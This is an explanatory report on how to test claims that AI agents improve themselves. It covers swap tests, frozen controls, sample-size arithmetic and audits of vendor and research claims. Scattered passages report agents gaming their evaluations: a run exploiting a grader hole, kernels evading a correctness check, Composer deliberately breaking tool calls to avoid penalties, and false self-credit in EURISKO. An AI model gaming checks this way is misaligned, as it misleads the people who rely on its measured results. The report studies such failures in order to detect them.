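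The papers failed even with this help, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. If the graders had accepted them, some interventions would have mattered more than others. Restarting a crashed program adds no ideas, but telling an agent that its writing is unclear is feedback on the work, and a paper written with that feedback couldn't have supported a claim of full autonomy.

Two questions are too few to support a general conclusion. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The graders had also spent months on their questions, and no human team attempted the same work in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

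Other evidence is more favourable to the agents. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that beat human baselines in 2026 at training a small language model quickly and at using weak models to train stronger ones, though in both tasks the goal was to raise a fixed score. For open-ended work, they cite two systems whose papers passed blind peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a leading language conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi the same year, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

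One acceptance means little unless we know how many papers were submitted. If each paper has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance among 20 submissions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The newest contrary evidence concerns AI that assists people. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI assistance had considerably sped up progress at Anthropic, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Salvaggio objects that progress on tasks with checkable answers doesn't imply progress on everything else self-improvement would require, and cites the shadow evaluations in support. Those evaluations do support the point for the models tested, but METR's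 estimate could also be right, since an agent that can't direct a research project may still save researchers a great deal of time.

### Records and a hands-off rerun

An outsider would need four kinds of record to establish how much people contributed. The first is a timestamped history of every change, naming the person or program that wrote it. The second is a log of interventions, including rejected drafts, restarts, hints and edits to the tests, because authorship alone would miss work like Lenat's weeding. The third is a list of all runs, including those that failed or that the company discarded. The fourth is the result of a rerun in which nobody intervenes. The agent must not be able to edit the first three, because it could introduce false credits like those in EURISKO.

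The invented log below covers a project that ends with a successful run. An outside tester later scored the agent's saved versions on a sealed test.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Engineers | Finish the first agent, the tasks and the grader | 30% |
| 3–5 March | Agent | Run 1 crashes | – |
| 6 March | Engineers | Fix the cause of the crash | 30% |
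| 6–10 March | Agent | Run 2 exploits a hole in the grader | – |
| 11 March | Engineers | Close the hole and restore the first agent, with the crash fixed | 30% |
| 11–19 March | Agent | Run 3 finishes without intervention | 30% |
| 20–31 March | Engineers | Study run 3, then rewrite the search tool and the instructions | 41% |
| 1–9 April | Agent | Run 4 finishes without intervention, keeping 12 of 90 proposed changes | 53% |
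| 10 April | Company | Announces that its agent improved itself, "autonomous for eight days" | – |

The announcement is true of run 4, in which the agent gained 12 points with no help. Over the whole project, the score rose from 30% to 53%, but engineers supplied 11 of those 23 points between runs. A reader who learns the starting and final scores will probably credit the agent with all 23. The engineers may also have contributed to the gain in run 4, which relied on their corrected grader and new search tool. The agent gained nothing in run 3, which was also autonomous for eight days.

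A hands-off rerun from the agent of 1 April would test whether run 4 was lucky, while one from the first agent would test whether the agent could have made the engineers' improvements itself. The company could fairly keep the corrected grader for the second test if it says so, since an evaluator fixed in advance only limits the scope of the claim. Run 3 was almost exactly this second test, so leaving it out of the announcement matters a great deal. But it was only one run, and several would be needed to show that the agent regularly fails from that starting point.

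For either test, the company should set the budget and stopping rule in advance, block everyone from editing the agent or the grader, and include crashes in the results.

A company can measure how much its reviewers add by keeping a second copy of the agent that accepts every change the loop recommends, unreviewed. This copy stays offline because the company can't stop reviewing changes to software its customers use, especially software that prepares tax returns. Later changes have to build on the unreviewed copy, so that its mistakes can accumulate as they would in an unsupervised product. The company then tests both copies on the same held-out cases, such as filed returns that neither has used. If the unreviewed copy does about as well, that is good evidence that the loop can select improvements without human review.

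## Testing whether the improvement process itself gets better

An agent can improve for months without human help even if the improver, the part of the system that proposes the changes, does not get better. Some developers claim that the improver gets better too, so that it would now do a better job on any agent, including the one it started with. Decagon, for example, says that each iteration makes the next one "faster and more precise".

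A better final agent doesn't prove that the improvement process itself got better, because a fixed improver can also produce steady gains, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. Comparing early gains with late ones is also inconclusive, because the later improver works on a different and usually better agent.

### The swap test

A swap test removes this difference by giving an earlier and a later improver the same agent to work on:

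1. The testers save complete copies of both improvers, including their prompts, memory and tools.
2. They choose a starting agent and make identical copies of it.
3. Each improver gets one copy, the same practice tasks and the same budget, and runs its loop.
4. The testers repeat this several times from the same start.
5. They score all the resulting agents on a sealed test.

The improver gain from starting agent s with budget B is then

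G(s) = Q(s, later, B) − Q(s, earlier, B)

where Q is the average sealed-test score of the agents that an improver produces. The starting agent's own score doesn't appear because it is the same for both improvers and cancels out.

Suppose an agent starts at 40 points and the original improver raises it to 50. The system then updates its improver, and the new version raises the agent from 50 to 56. From the run alone, the improver seems to have got worse, since its gain fell from 10 points to 6. The table adds two invented results that only a swap test could supply. Scores from the run are in bold.

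| Starting agent | After the earlier improver | After the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent (40) | **50** | 54 |
| Improved agent (50) | 53 | **56** |

The later improver beats the earlier one by 4 points when both start from the original agent, and by 3 when both start from the improved agent. Its gain in the run was smaller only because the agent had fewer faults left. But if the earlier improver had also reached 56 from the improved agent, G would be zero for that agent, and the run would still have produced the same scores.

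More runs of the same kind would not help. Chen and colleagues, whose survey of 114 papers defines the swap test, prove this for a system in which the agent's state completely determines its improver. That is nearly true of a system that edits its improver only through its own saved changes. Each agent then appears with only one improver. Whatever the results are, one can explain them by supposing that the improver makes no difference and that the agent's state alone determines the gain. This explanation fits the data from any number of reruns just as well as the explanation that the improver got better. To tell the two apart, someone has to run an improver on an agent that it didn't come with. (Chance differences between runs sometimes create such pairs, and the proof assumes that improver and agent can be separated.)

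The swap test also needs repeated runs. Suppose three runs of the later improver from the improved agent end at 55, 58 and 55, and three of the earlier one end at 52, 54 and 53. If the improvers were equally good, all three later results would beat all three earlier ones only one time in 20. Both improvers should also use the same underlying model, unless the system trained the newer model itself. Otherwise, the later improver may do better only because the vendor switched to a better model.

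### Evolving and frozen improvers

A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. It measures how much a developer gains over a full run by letting the improver change, which may be all the developer needs to know.

If a run with an evolving improver finishes ahead of a run that keeps the original improver, that doesn't show that the later improver is better, because the two runs soon contain different agents. The evolving run might give its agent a good search tool early on, by luck, which would make every later edit easier. That run would finish ahead even if its final improver did no better than the original when both started from the same agent. A system might also spend so much of its budget rewriting its improver that its agent finishes behind, although the improver is now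 better.

### What compounding would require

Gains in an improver's ability compound if they grow from one update to the next. Suppose four successive improvers each work on a copy of the same starting agent and add 5, 6, 8 and 11 points. Each new improver beats the last by a larger margin (1, 2, then 3 points), so the gains compound. If the improvers had added 5, 8, 10 and 11 points, each would still beat the last, but by a smaller margin (3, 2, then 1). The claim "Each cycle makes the next one better" would be true in both cases.

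To show compounding, the developer therefore has to run a series of swap tests, with reruns, over a stated number of updates. The starting agent has to be weak enough that even the best improver doesn't bring it near the test's maximum score. The developer also has to report the total cost, because if each update costs twice as much as the last, larger gains may only be the result of higher spending.

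### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since 1 September. They kept all 114 that report building and running an improvement loop and claim an improvement, including papers whose loops failed. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation. The search misses similar work that uses other terms.

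An AI assistant read each paper and proposed 30 codes for it, such as whether the final test used tasks that had also guided the loop. As a check, a person coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. Chen and colleagues used these disagreements to clarify their rules, then recoded all the papers on the affected items, again with AI assistance. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, then reviewed the 177 disagreements and sided with the person on 174. No person checked most of the codes outside the sample.

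| Evidence or problem | All 90 papers | The 22 of them in the human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Final test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Two or more loop reruns, each with audited results | 22% | 14% |
| Claimed scope wider than the tested scope | 30% | 55% |

The AI-assisted coding seems to have been too generous, especially about whether tests were really separate from the loop. On that item, the assistant and the person agreed on only 67% of papers in the first round, compared with 97% for audited reruns, so the 22% is more trustworthy than the 60%. The sample is small, and its 14% is just three papers, but it supports the main finding that researchers test the final agent much more often than they test whether the loop works a second time. Of the 90 papers, 66 report a single run of the loop or don't state the number of runs.

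Even a test on unused tasks can mislead. Chen and colleagues prove that a loop whose proposals never help will still show a rising development score, as the earlier discussion of noise explained, while its average gain on a fair audit is zero. An audit is fair in this sense only if its grader doesn't favour the kind of agent that the loop selects. Their remaining proof concerns graders that do. Let b be the amount by which the development judge overrates an agent, and λ the share of this bias that the audit's grader has too. On average,

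measured gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start)

If the loop raises the judge's bias by 10 points and the audit's grader shares half of that increase, the audit overstates the gain by 5 points. A grader from another company may still share some of the bias. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

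Of the 90 papers, 26 claim that their improver got better. A separate coder, who didn't see the earlier codes, classified the evidence that each one offers:

| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Swap test with equal budgets | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated equal budget | 3 |
| Evolving improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Most of these researchers ran a relevant experiment, and the new process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. But in most cases the experiment couldn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one. The requirement of an identical start is also easy to miss. SwarmRSI was coded as having a swap test in both rounds of coding, before Chen and colleagues noticed that the later improver brought pieces of earlier solutions with it.

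Better-known work has the same gap. Of the 20 representative systems another survey selected, eight are claimed to produce a better improver, but only STOP, the self-rewriting program from 2023, was tested by comparing earlier and later versions from the same starting point.

### What the four matched comparisons found

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) tested each version of its improver on the same programming problem, starting from the same initial solution. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell over 25 runs, and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. The average score also fell with Mixtral, an open model.

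Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five new kinds of problem. It beat the original improver on all five. On one type of logic puzzle the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. This is good evidence that an improver can get better in a way that transfers to new problems, though one selected improver doesn't show what a typical run produces. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that such an improver isn't necessarily better at improving itself, which compounding would require.

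**MetaRSI.** *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can create training data, edit its scaffold and train its model's weights. A higher level revises the rules for choosing among these steps. After one round of improvement, Tan and colleagues copied the system and improved one copy with the original improver and the other with the revised one. The original improver added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks, and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver did better on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The results are averages over five runs. Of the four comparisons, this one comes closest to the ideal design.

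Tan and colleagues also continued both versions to five rounds and call the result compounding. The total gain was 26.2 points with a changing improver and 20.7 with a frozen one. But the gain per round fell in both cases, from 7.2 points in round two to 1.4 in round five with the changing improver, and from 4.9 to 0.7 with the frozen one. The difference between them therefore shrank from 2.3 points a round to 0.7, although the ratio grew from about one and a half to two. We can't tell from either comparison whether the improver gains grew, because after round two the improvers were working on different systems. The experiment therefore contains only one swap test.

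*Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. The system follows written drawing instructions, which a language model revises after people comment on the figures. A second text, the updater, guides these revisions. Yuan and colleagues gave the original updater and a learned one the same instructions and comments, then used each revised set of instructions to draw figures for 48 new papers. The share of required relations shown correctly was 9.9 percentage points higher with the learned updater's instructions.

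That is a large effect, but the updater didn't improve on its own. People supplied the comments, chose between competing revisions and approved the winners. The updater had also been through the round that produced those comments, so some of its advantage may be specific to them. Sivia is unusual in having both kinds of comparison. Over the whole run, the system with a changing updater finished 9.4 points ahead of one with a frozen updater, so the two designs agree in this case.

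**MASS**, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses one model to do research tasks, judge the results and design workflows that divide the work among copies of itself. The model then trains on its best work. Lee and colleagues report that the trained model finds good workflows faster than the original did, and that its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%. Both abilities are part of the improver, so this is evidence that the improver got better. It is doubtful that the gain extends beyond research tasks. Other models judged the trained model's research to be better, but Chen and colleagues point out that its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks with executable tests, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

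Improvers can get better, at least over a few updates and in the settings where researchers have looked. Only the STOP and MetaRSI papers report audited reruns of the whole loop. STOP also compares several successive improvers from the same start, but Zelikman and colleagues report only that the average score rose, not that each update added more than the last. None of the four papers shows that improvers' gains compound. Researchers may also be less likely to publish comparisons that fail.

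### What the test costs

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a full account of AIDE², Weco's self-rewriting research agent, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In a careful swap test, they compared the best agent from the first 50 steps of their main run with the human-built agent that had produced it, and found no difference in how well the two drove the improvement loop. Each improver made three runs of 50 steps, and both started from the same agent.

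The new improver's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built one's at 0.782. The new improver came close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to conclude anything from this difference. They call the result inconclusive and say a firmer answer would be prohibitively expensive. Their six runs already took three times as many steps as the eight-day run that made AIDE² known. Chen and colleagues don't count this among the four because Srikanth and colleagues never claim that their improver got better.

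The number of runs depends mainly on how much the loop's results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each improver needs about

n ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's three runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point improver gain takes about ten runs per improver. At the $22,000 that its SWE-bench run cost, 20 runs would come to $440,000. But SelfSearch, which leaves benchmark testing out of its loop, found one of its agents for $4.03, and 20 such searches would cost about $80 before the final tests. A developer can also give each improver only a few edits to make, at the price of learning nothing about longer runs.

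Equal budgets in the swap test don't include the cost of creating the later improver. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes matching the budgets of the two continuations and accounting for total cost separately. If updating an improver cost as much as ten ordinary runs, the later version might win the swap test and still be a poor investment, because the earlier one could have used the same money for ten more runs.

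### When a missing test counts against a claim

When a paper doesn't report a test, Chen and colleagues treat the test as absent rather than failed. That is right for a survey of evidence, since an improver may have got better whether or not anyone checked. But a missing test can still make a claim less likely to be true, depending on how easy the test would have been to run.

Suppose a reader thinks a vendor's claim is as likely to be true as false. If the test is cheap, perhaps 60% of vendors with a better improver would publish a favourable result, while 5% of the others would get one by luck and publish it. If the vendor publishes no favourable result, the probability that its claim is true then falls from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If the test is so expensive that only 5% and 1% would publish one, the probability falls only to 49%.

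The full test seems more likely to be expensive for academic papers. Only 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver include it, so we can infer little from its absence in any one paper. A vendor whose improver edits written procedures has less excuse for omitting it. Decagon, for example, already has a benchmark that compares Autopilot with human agent builders, and it could add an old version of Autopilot running on the current model.

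The cost of the test doesn't make the claim better supported in either case. If a sealed test shows that the agent improved, a developer who can't afford a swap test can still report that, and say that nobody has measured whether the improver got better.

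## Checking claims about products in use

A laboratory agent can attempt the same tasks in March and September, but a product's September requests come from different people with different problems. Suppose a company reports that its customer-service agent resolved 55% of requests in March and 65% in September. The agent may have learned something, but other changes could also have raised the figure.

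The agent's score may have risen because the work became easier. If the company redesigns a confusing bill, for example, the agent stops getting the hardest complaints. Customers also learn over a few months which details to include and which problems to take straight to a person, so the agent gets clearer requests.

The model may also have changed, and a vendor doesn't have to announce it. Cursor sells a programming tool that runs partly on its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Composer 2.5 also improved through larger-scale training and new learning methods. A customer who compares spring with summer therefore sees the effects of both the frequent releases and these bigger changes.

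All these changes would also affect a frozen control. If an unchanged copy of the March agent resolved 60% of the September requests, learning would explain at most 5 of the 10 points.

### A field test, step by step

A company that wants to know what its agent has learned can run it side by side with a frozen control:

1. Before the test, write down the claim, the measure, the number of tasks and the end date. "Resolved" might mean that the customer confirmed the solution or only that the customer didn't write again within a week. A company that chooses between these afterwards can pick the more flattering one.
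2. Save a complete copy of the agent, including its prompts, memory, tools and code, as the frozen control.
3. Pin the same model version in both copies. If the provider retires it, switch both copies on the same day and report the two periods separately.
4. Give both copies everything that people supply, such as new prices and policies. The frozen control should lack only what the agent taught itself.
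5. Assign each customer to one copy at random, and keep the two memories apart.
6. Have graders judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.
7. Record the cost of each task, including the cost of learning, and the tasks that only the frozen control can still do.

Random assignment controls for changes in tasks over time and for customers' growing skill because both groups change in the same way. Assigning each customer to one copy of the agent, instead of assigning each request separately, prevents either copy from benefiting from the other's partial work on a problem.

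The length of the test affects what the result means. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) measures the value of learning as the average difference from a frozen agent over all T tasks:

J = (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(learning agent) − uₜ(frozen agent)]

where uₜ is how well an agent did on task t. If the learning agent's lead grows steadily from 0 to 10 points, J is 5. That is the right figure for what the customer gained over the whole period, but a claim about how good the agent has become needs a comparison at the end.

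*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tracks gains over time by copying an agent's stored memories or skills at each checkpoint and testing the copy on held-out tasks, so the live agent learns nothing from the test. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that the score of a system that answers questions about sports data rose from 78.2 in version 1 to 89.0 in version 30 on one fixed test set. The highest score was 89.5, in version 19, so the last eleven updates brought no net gain in score. *Sports Agent* also recommends using fixed-set tests to decide which versions to release. If its developers used this set that way, some of the rise could come from choosing versions that happened to score well on it.

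Results from one deployment are also weak evidence about the next, since an agent's memory depends on the tasks it happens to encounter. Kargwal's *Self-improving agents* describes a 2026 re-test of ReasoningBank, a memory method. It raised success on web tasks by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. A vendor that promises improvement to future customers should therefore test several deployments and switch learning off in some, chosen at random.

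### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the frozen control resolves a share p₁ of requests and the learning agent a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a rise from 60% to 65%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,470, or 2,940 tasks in all. A rise to 70% would need only about 350 in each group, while a rise to 62% would need about 9,330. With 100 tasks in each group, the chance of detecting the 5-point rise is only about 11%.

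The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but requests from the same customer often succeed or fail together. This multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per customer and ρ is their correlation. With five requests per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 1,470 to about 2,060.

A vendor may not want to give half its customers the frozen control, which is an old version of the agent. It could send the control only a tenth of the requests, but the test would then need about 830 tasks for the control and 7,500 for the learning agent, nearly three times the total for equal groups.

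When a task can be repeated harmlessly, such as drafting a document or fixing a copy of some code, the learning agent and the frozen one can both attempt it. Suppose the learning agent succeeds on 10% of tasks that the frozen one fails, and fails on 5% that the frozen one solves. The net gain is again 5 points, but about 470 tasks are enough to detect it, because only the tasks on which the agents differ help show which is better.

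This design also reveals tasks that have started to fail. In the example, the learning agent fails one in twelve of the tasks that the frozen one could do, which may matter more to a customer than the average. Some of these failures will be due to chance, so the testers should also run the frozen control twice and count how many results change between the two runs.

Average success doesn't show every change in an agent's performance. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their starting versions over eight attempts per task. Average success rose for eleven of them, and ten solved more tasks at least once. For one banking agent, average success fell by 1.2 points while the share of tasks it solved at least once rose by 1.0 point.

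### "Unproved" and "false"

A claim is unproved if nobody has published a test that could support it. Calling it false requires a test that could have found the claimed effect but didn't. Sakana's most extreme speedups were false because some of its kernels had avoided the correctness check. Most marketing claims don't have such strong evidence against them.

A test that finds no difference counts against a claim only if it was large enough to detect the claimed gain. If both groups of 1,470 requests end at 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±3.5 points, which rules out a 5-point gain but not a 2-point one. With 100 requests in each group, the interval is about ±14 points, so the same result would rule out neither.

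### Cursor's training on live use

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that includes commercial coding products, found that many keep memories or skills, fewer change their scaffold, and none publicly offers weight updates learned from a customer's own code. Cursor does change weights, but it learns from its users as a whole. Jackson and colleagues' page and three other companies' pages make these claims:

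| Product | The company's words | What changes | Who accepts changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | "an improved version of Composer behind Auto as often as every five hours" | Model weights | Cursor, after running its test suites |
| Hermes Agent | "gets more capable the longer it runs" | Memory and skills | The agent |
| MiniMax M2.7 | "ran entirely autonomously"; "a 30% performance improvement on internal evaluation sets" | Scaffold code, instructions and sampling settings | M2.7 |
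| Salesforce's agents | "Each spin of the wheel makes the next one faster" | Prompts, tools, stored knowledge and workflow | The loop or a person, as the customer chooses |

Cursor's claim has the best evidence. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then ran an A/B test, which compares versions in live use over the same period. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

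This supports the claim of a better product, because comparing versions at the same time on real work rules out most of the other explanations that before-and-after figures leave open. However, Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or error range and don't describe the version they compared against. The sample was probably large enough. If the comparison version's edits stayed 80% of the time, detecting a 2.28% increase in that rate would take about 7,300 edits in each group, which is few for a product with Cursor's traffic. The missing description matters more, because any other difference between the versions could explain part of the gain.

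The first measure also has a weakness, because an agent can raise the share of its edits that survive by avoiding difficult ones. During training, Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Cursor should therefore also report how many edits survive in total. The share can rise much more than the total, as in Cursor's earlier results for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

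Cursor has not proved that every release is an improvement. It checks for significant regressions before each one, but a version that is no better than the last could pass. If the 2.28% gain had come from 20 equal updates, detecting the effect of a single update would take 400 times as many edits as detecting the whole gain, or about 2.9 million in each group.

Jackson and colleagues don't claim that Composer does this alone. The training process had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and engineers repaired the reward. The updates still count as self-improvement under Ren and colleagues' broad definition, since the data come from the agent's own activity.

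### Hermes Agent

Nous Research gives no performance figures with its claim about Hermes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how the agent learns. After some of its work, a second run of the model reviews what happened and, without needing anyone's approval, writes or revises skills that the agent can use in later tasks.

These skills vary in quality. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online shop, Hermes wrote itself a skill for running the shop in 17 of 24 runs. Some of these skills cited evidence for their rules, while others were unstructured or repetitive.

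Two outside tests measured whether the material Hermes saves helps it. In one, *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Hermes 26 scenarios of about eight short sessions each. They cleared the conversation between sessions, then ran the later sessions with and without access to the saved material. The model, prompt, tools and grader were the same in both conditions. Access raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, which had the smallest gain, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.04.

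The gains were largest where Hermes had to remember a fact (0.23 to 0.37) or replace an outdated one (0.12 to 0.36), and smaller where it had to repeat a multi-step procedure (0.03 to 0.19). A fourth group of scenarios tested whether Hermes looked up information that the researchers had stored for it, so the gains there (0.05 to 0.11) measure retrieval rather than learning.

The other test used abstract puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into another. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave the agent 25 kinds of puzzle eight times each, with a new grid every time. It penalized the agent for using worked examples and for wrong answers, and compared it with the same agent whose memory was wiped before every puzzle. Hermes as shipped, running on GPT-6 Luna, showed no measurable reduction in penalties compared with the wiped version. It loaded its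 skills whenever a kind of puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice.

When Lenton and colleagues asked Hermes to save anything useful, its costs on familiar puzzles fell by 18%, with a confidence interval from −1% to 39%. That gain is unproved, since the result is compatible with both no effect and a large one. When they told it to write, check and store a program for each puzzle, it and two other agents cut their costs by between 62% and 72%. Hermes could evidently reuse experience but needed to be told what to keep. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though it makes none of the three agents tested.

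Together these tests support a narrower claim than the slogan, that Hermes does better on later tasks that depend on facts and corrections it has saved. The puzzle results are evidence against the broader claim that it improves at every kind of work, although they can't rule out a small gain. Whether Hermes keeps improving over weeks or months remains unproved, because turning its memory on and off after a few sessions doesn't measure that.

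### MiniMax, Salesforce and Poetiq

MiniMax's claim of a 30% gain is hard to interpret because the company gives no starting score. If the agent had started at 40%, a relative gain of 30% would take it to 52%, while a gain of 30 points would take it to 70%. The company also describes an internal scaffold that builds its own evaluation sets, and gives the 30% run as an example of this work. If that run used test questions the system chose itself, the score is even weaker evidence of improvement.

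Some of the gain came from searching for better sampling settings, such as temperature, which an ordinary tuning program could also do. The other changes included more specific instructions and a check for repetitive loops. MiniMax reports no frozen control or ordinary tuning run for comparison, so the claim of a better product is plausible but unproved.

MiniMax also entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions, using a simple scaffold that let it criticise and revise its work for 24 hours. Over three trials, it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions. The benchmark is public and the runs were repeated, but MiniMax gives no score for the same agent without self-criticism, so we can't tell how much criticising and revising its work contributed to the result.

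Salesforce describes an improver that gets better with each cycle and says the loop "compounds". Its evidence is a story about two imaginary teams that launch the same agent on the same model. Only one team switches on the improvement loop, and three months later its agent is far better. Salesforce gives no measured results for its own agents and says it is testing these methods with selected customers.

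Improvement cycles may get faster, because lessons from earlier fixes could help the system find the next fault. They may also get slower, because every accepted fix becomes a permanent test that later proposals have to pass. Only measurement can show which effect is larger. Until someone publishes a measurement, it is unproved that the system gets better at improving itself or that its improvements compound.

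The imaginary story is close to a good experiment, which Salesforce could run. The company says its agents handle more than 11 million calls a day. Even at 100 calls per task, that would be 110,000 tasks a day, although they are spread over many customers' agents. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 2,940 tasks. Measuring whether the loop itself had improved would also require a swap test.

Unlike the other four, Poetiq, which builds scaffolds around other companies' models, has a headline result that an outside body verified. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC puzzle benchmarks, confirmed that Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. The higher score is good evidence of a better product for a buyer who cares only about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the scaffold beats other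 ways of spending $31 per task, such as a majority vote over 38 runs of the original model.

Poetiq's ARC Prize score is weak evidence of self-improvement. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement loops of this type as working on one task at a time, which makes them within-run refinement. ARC Prize checked the score but not how Poetiq arrived at its scaffold, so the result can't show whether people or software made the improvements. The Decoder later reported that Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 after changes to both prompt and code, but ARC Prize had not yet officially tested that version.

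### What outsiders can check

Unlike a laboratory, a customer has a record of the work the agent will have to do. Someone who uses Hermes can copy its folder of skills and memories on the first day and set aside some tasks that the agent never sees. Months later, the customer can run those tasks with the old folder and the current one, using the same model each time. If the agent does better with the current folder, something it saved was useful.

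Customers of hosted products usually can't restore an old version themselves. They can ask the vendor to keep one, assign it a random tenth of their requests and write the measure into the contract. Small customers will still have trouble telling improvement from noise. With 100 requests in each group, a test can reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 78%, but not a smaller one, so several small customers may need to pool their results.

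A journalist can compare a company's statements and ask for missing details. MiniMax's public model card, for example, repeats the 30% improvement but omits that it was measured on internal evaluation sets. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* reports a 17-hour run that needed only a system prompt and "a few nudges" from people. A journalist could ask for the text of those nudges, since one might contain the decisive idea.

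Journalists can also look for outside tests, which exist for Hermes and Poetiq. ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks private so that developers can't prepare for them, though testing a commercial model means sending tasks to a company's servers. A newspaper could pay for its own small test of a product that anyone can install. Although MiniMax's model is public, a newspaper could not reproduce the 30% figure because the evaluation sets are internal.

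A regulator with the power to demand records can check what a company chose not to publish. For Cursor's test, it could ask for the number of users, the rules for assigning them and the exact version in the control group, then recalculate the result. It could also ask for every other test the company ran. If a company runs ten independent tests of changes that do nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level, and the company may publish only that one.

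If a company didn't keep a frozen copy of its old agent as a control, outsiders can't recover one. Old logs record how that agent behaved with past customers, but they don't contain its answers to this month's requests.

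## METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that AI speeds up its research

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, study internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside audit so far of a claim related to self-improvement.

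Anthropic's staff use Claude, the company's model, to write code and run experiments, and that work leads to a better Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude rewrites itself unaided; the whole company, including its people, improves the model. METR had no second Anthropic whose researchers work without AI to use as a control, so it had to compare the company with its own past.

### More code and more progress

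Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, and no outsider had audited them.

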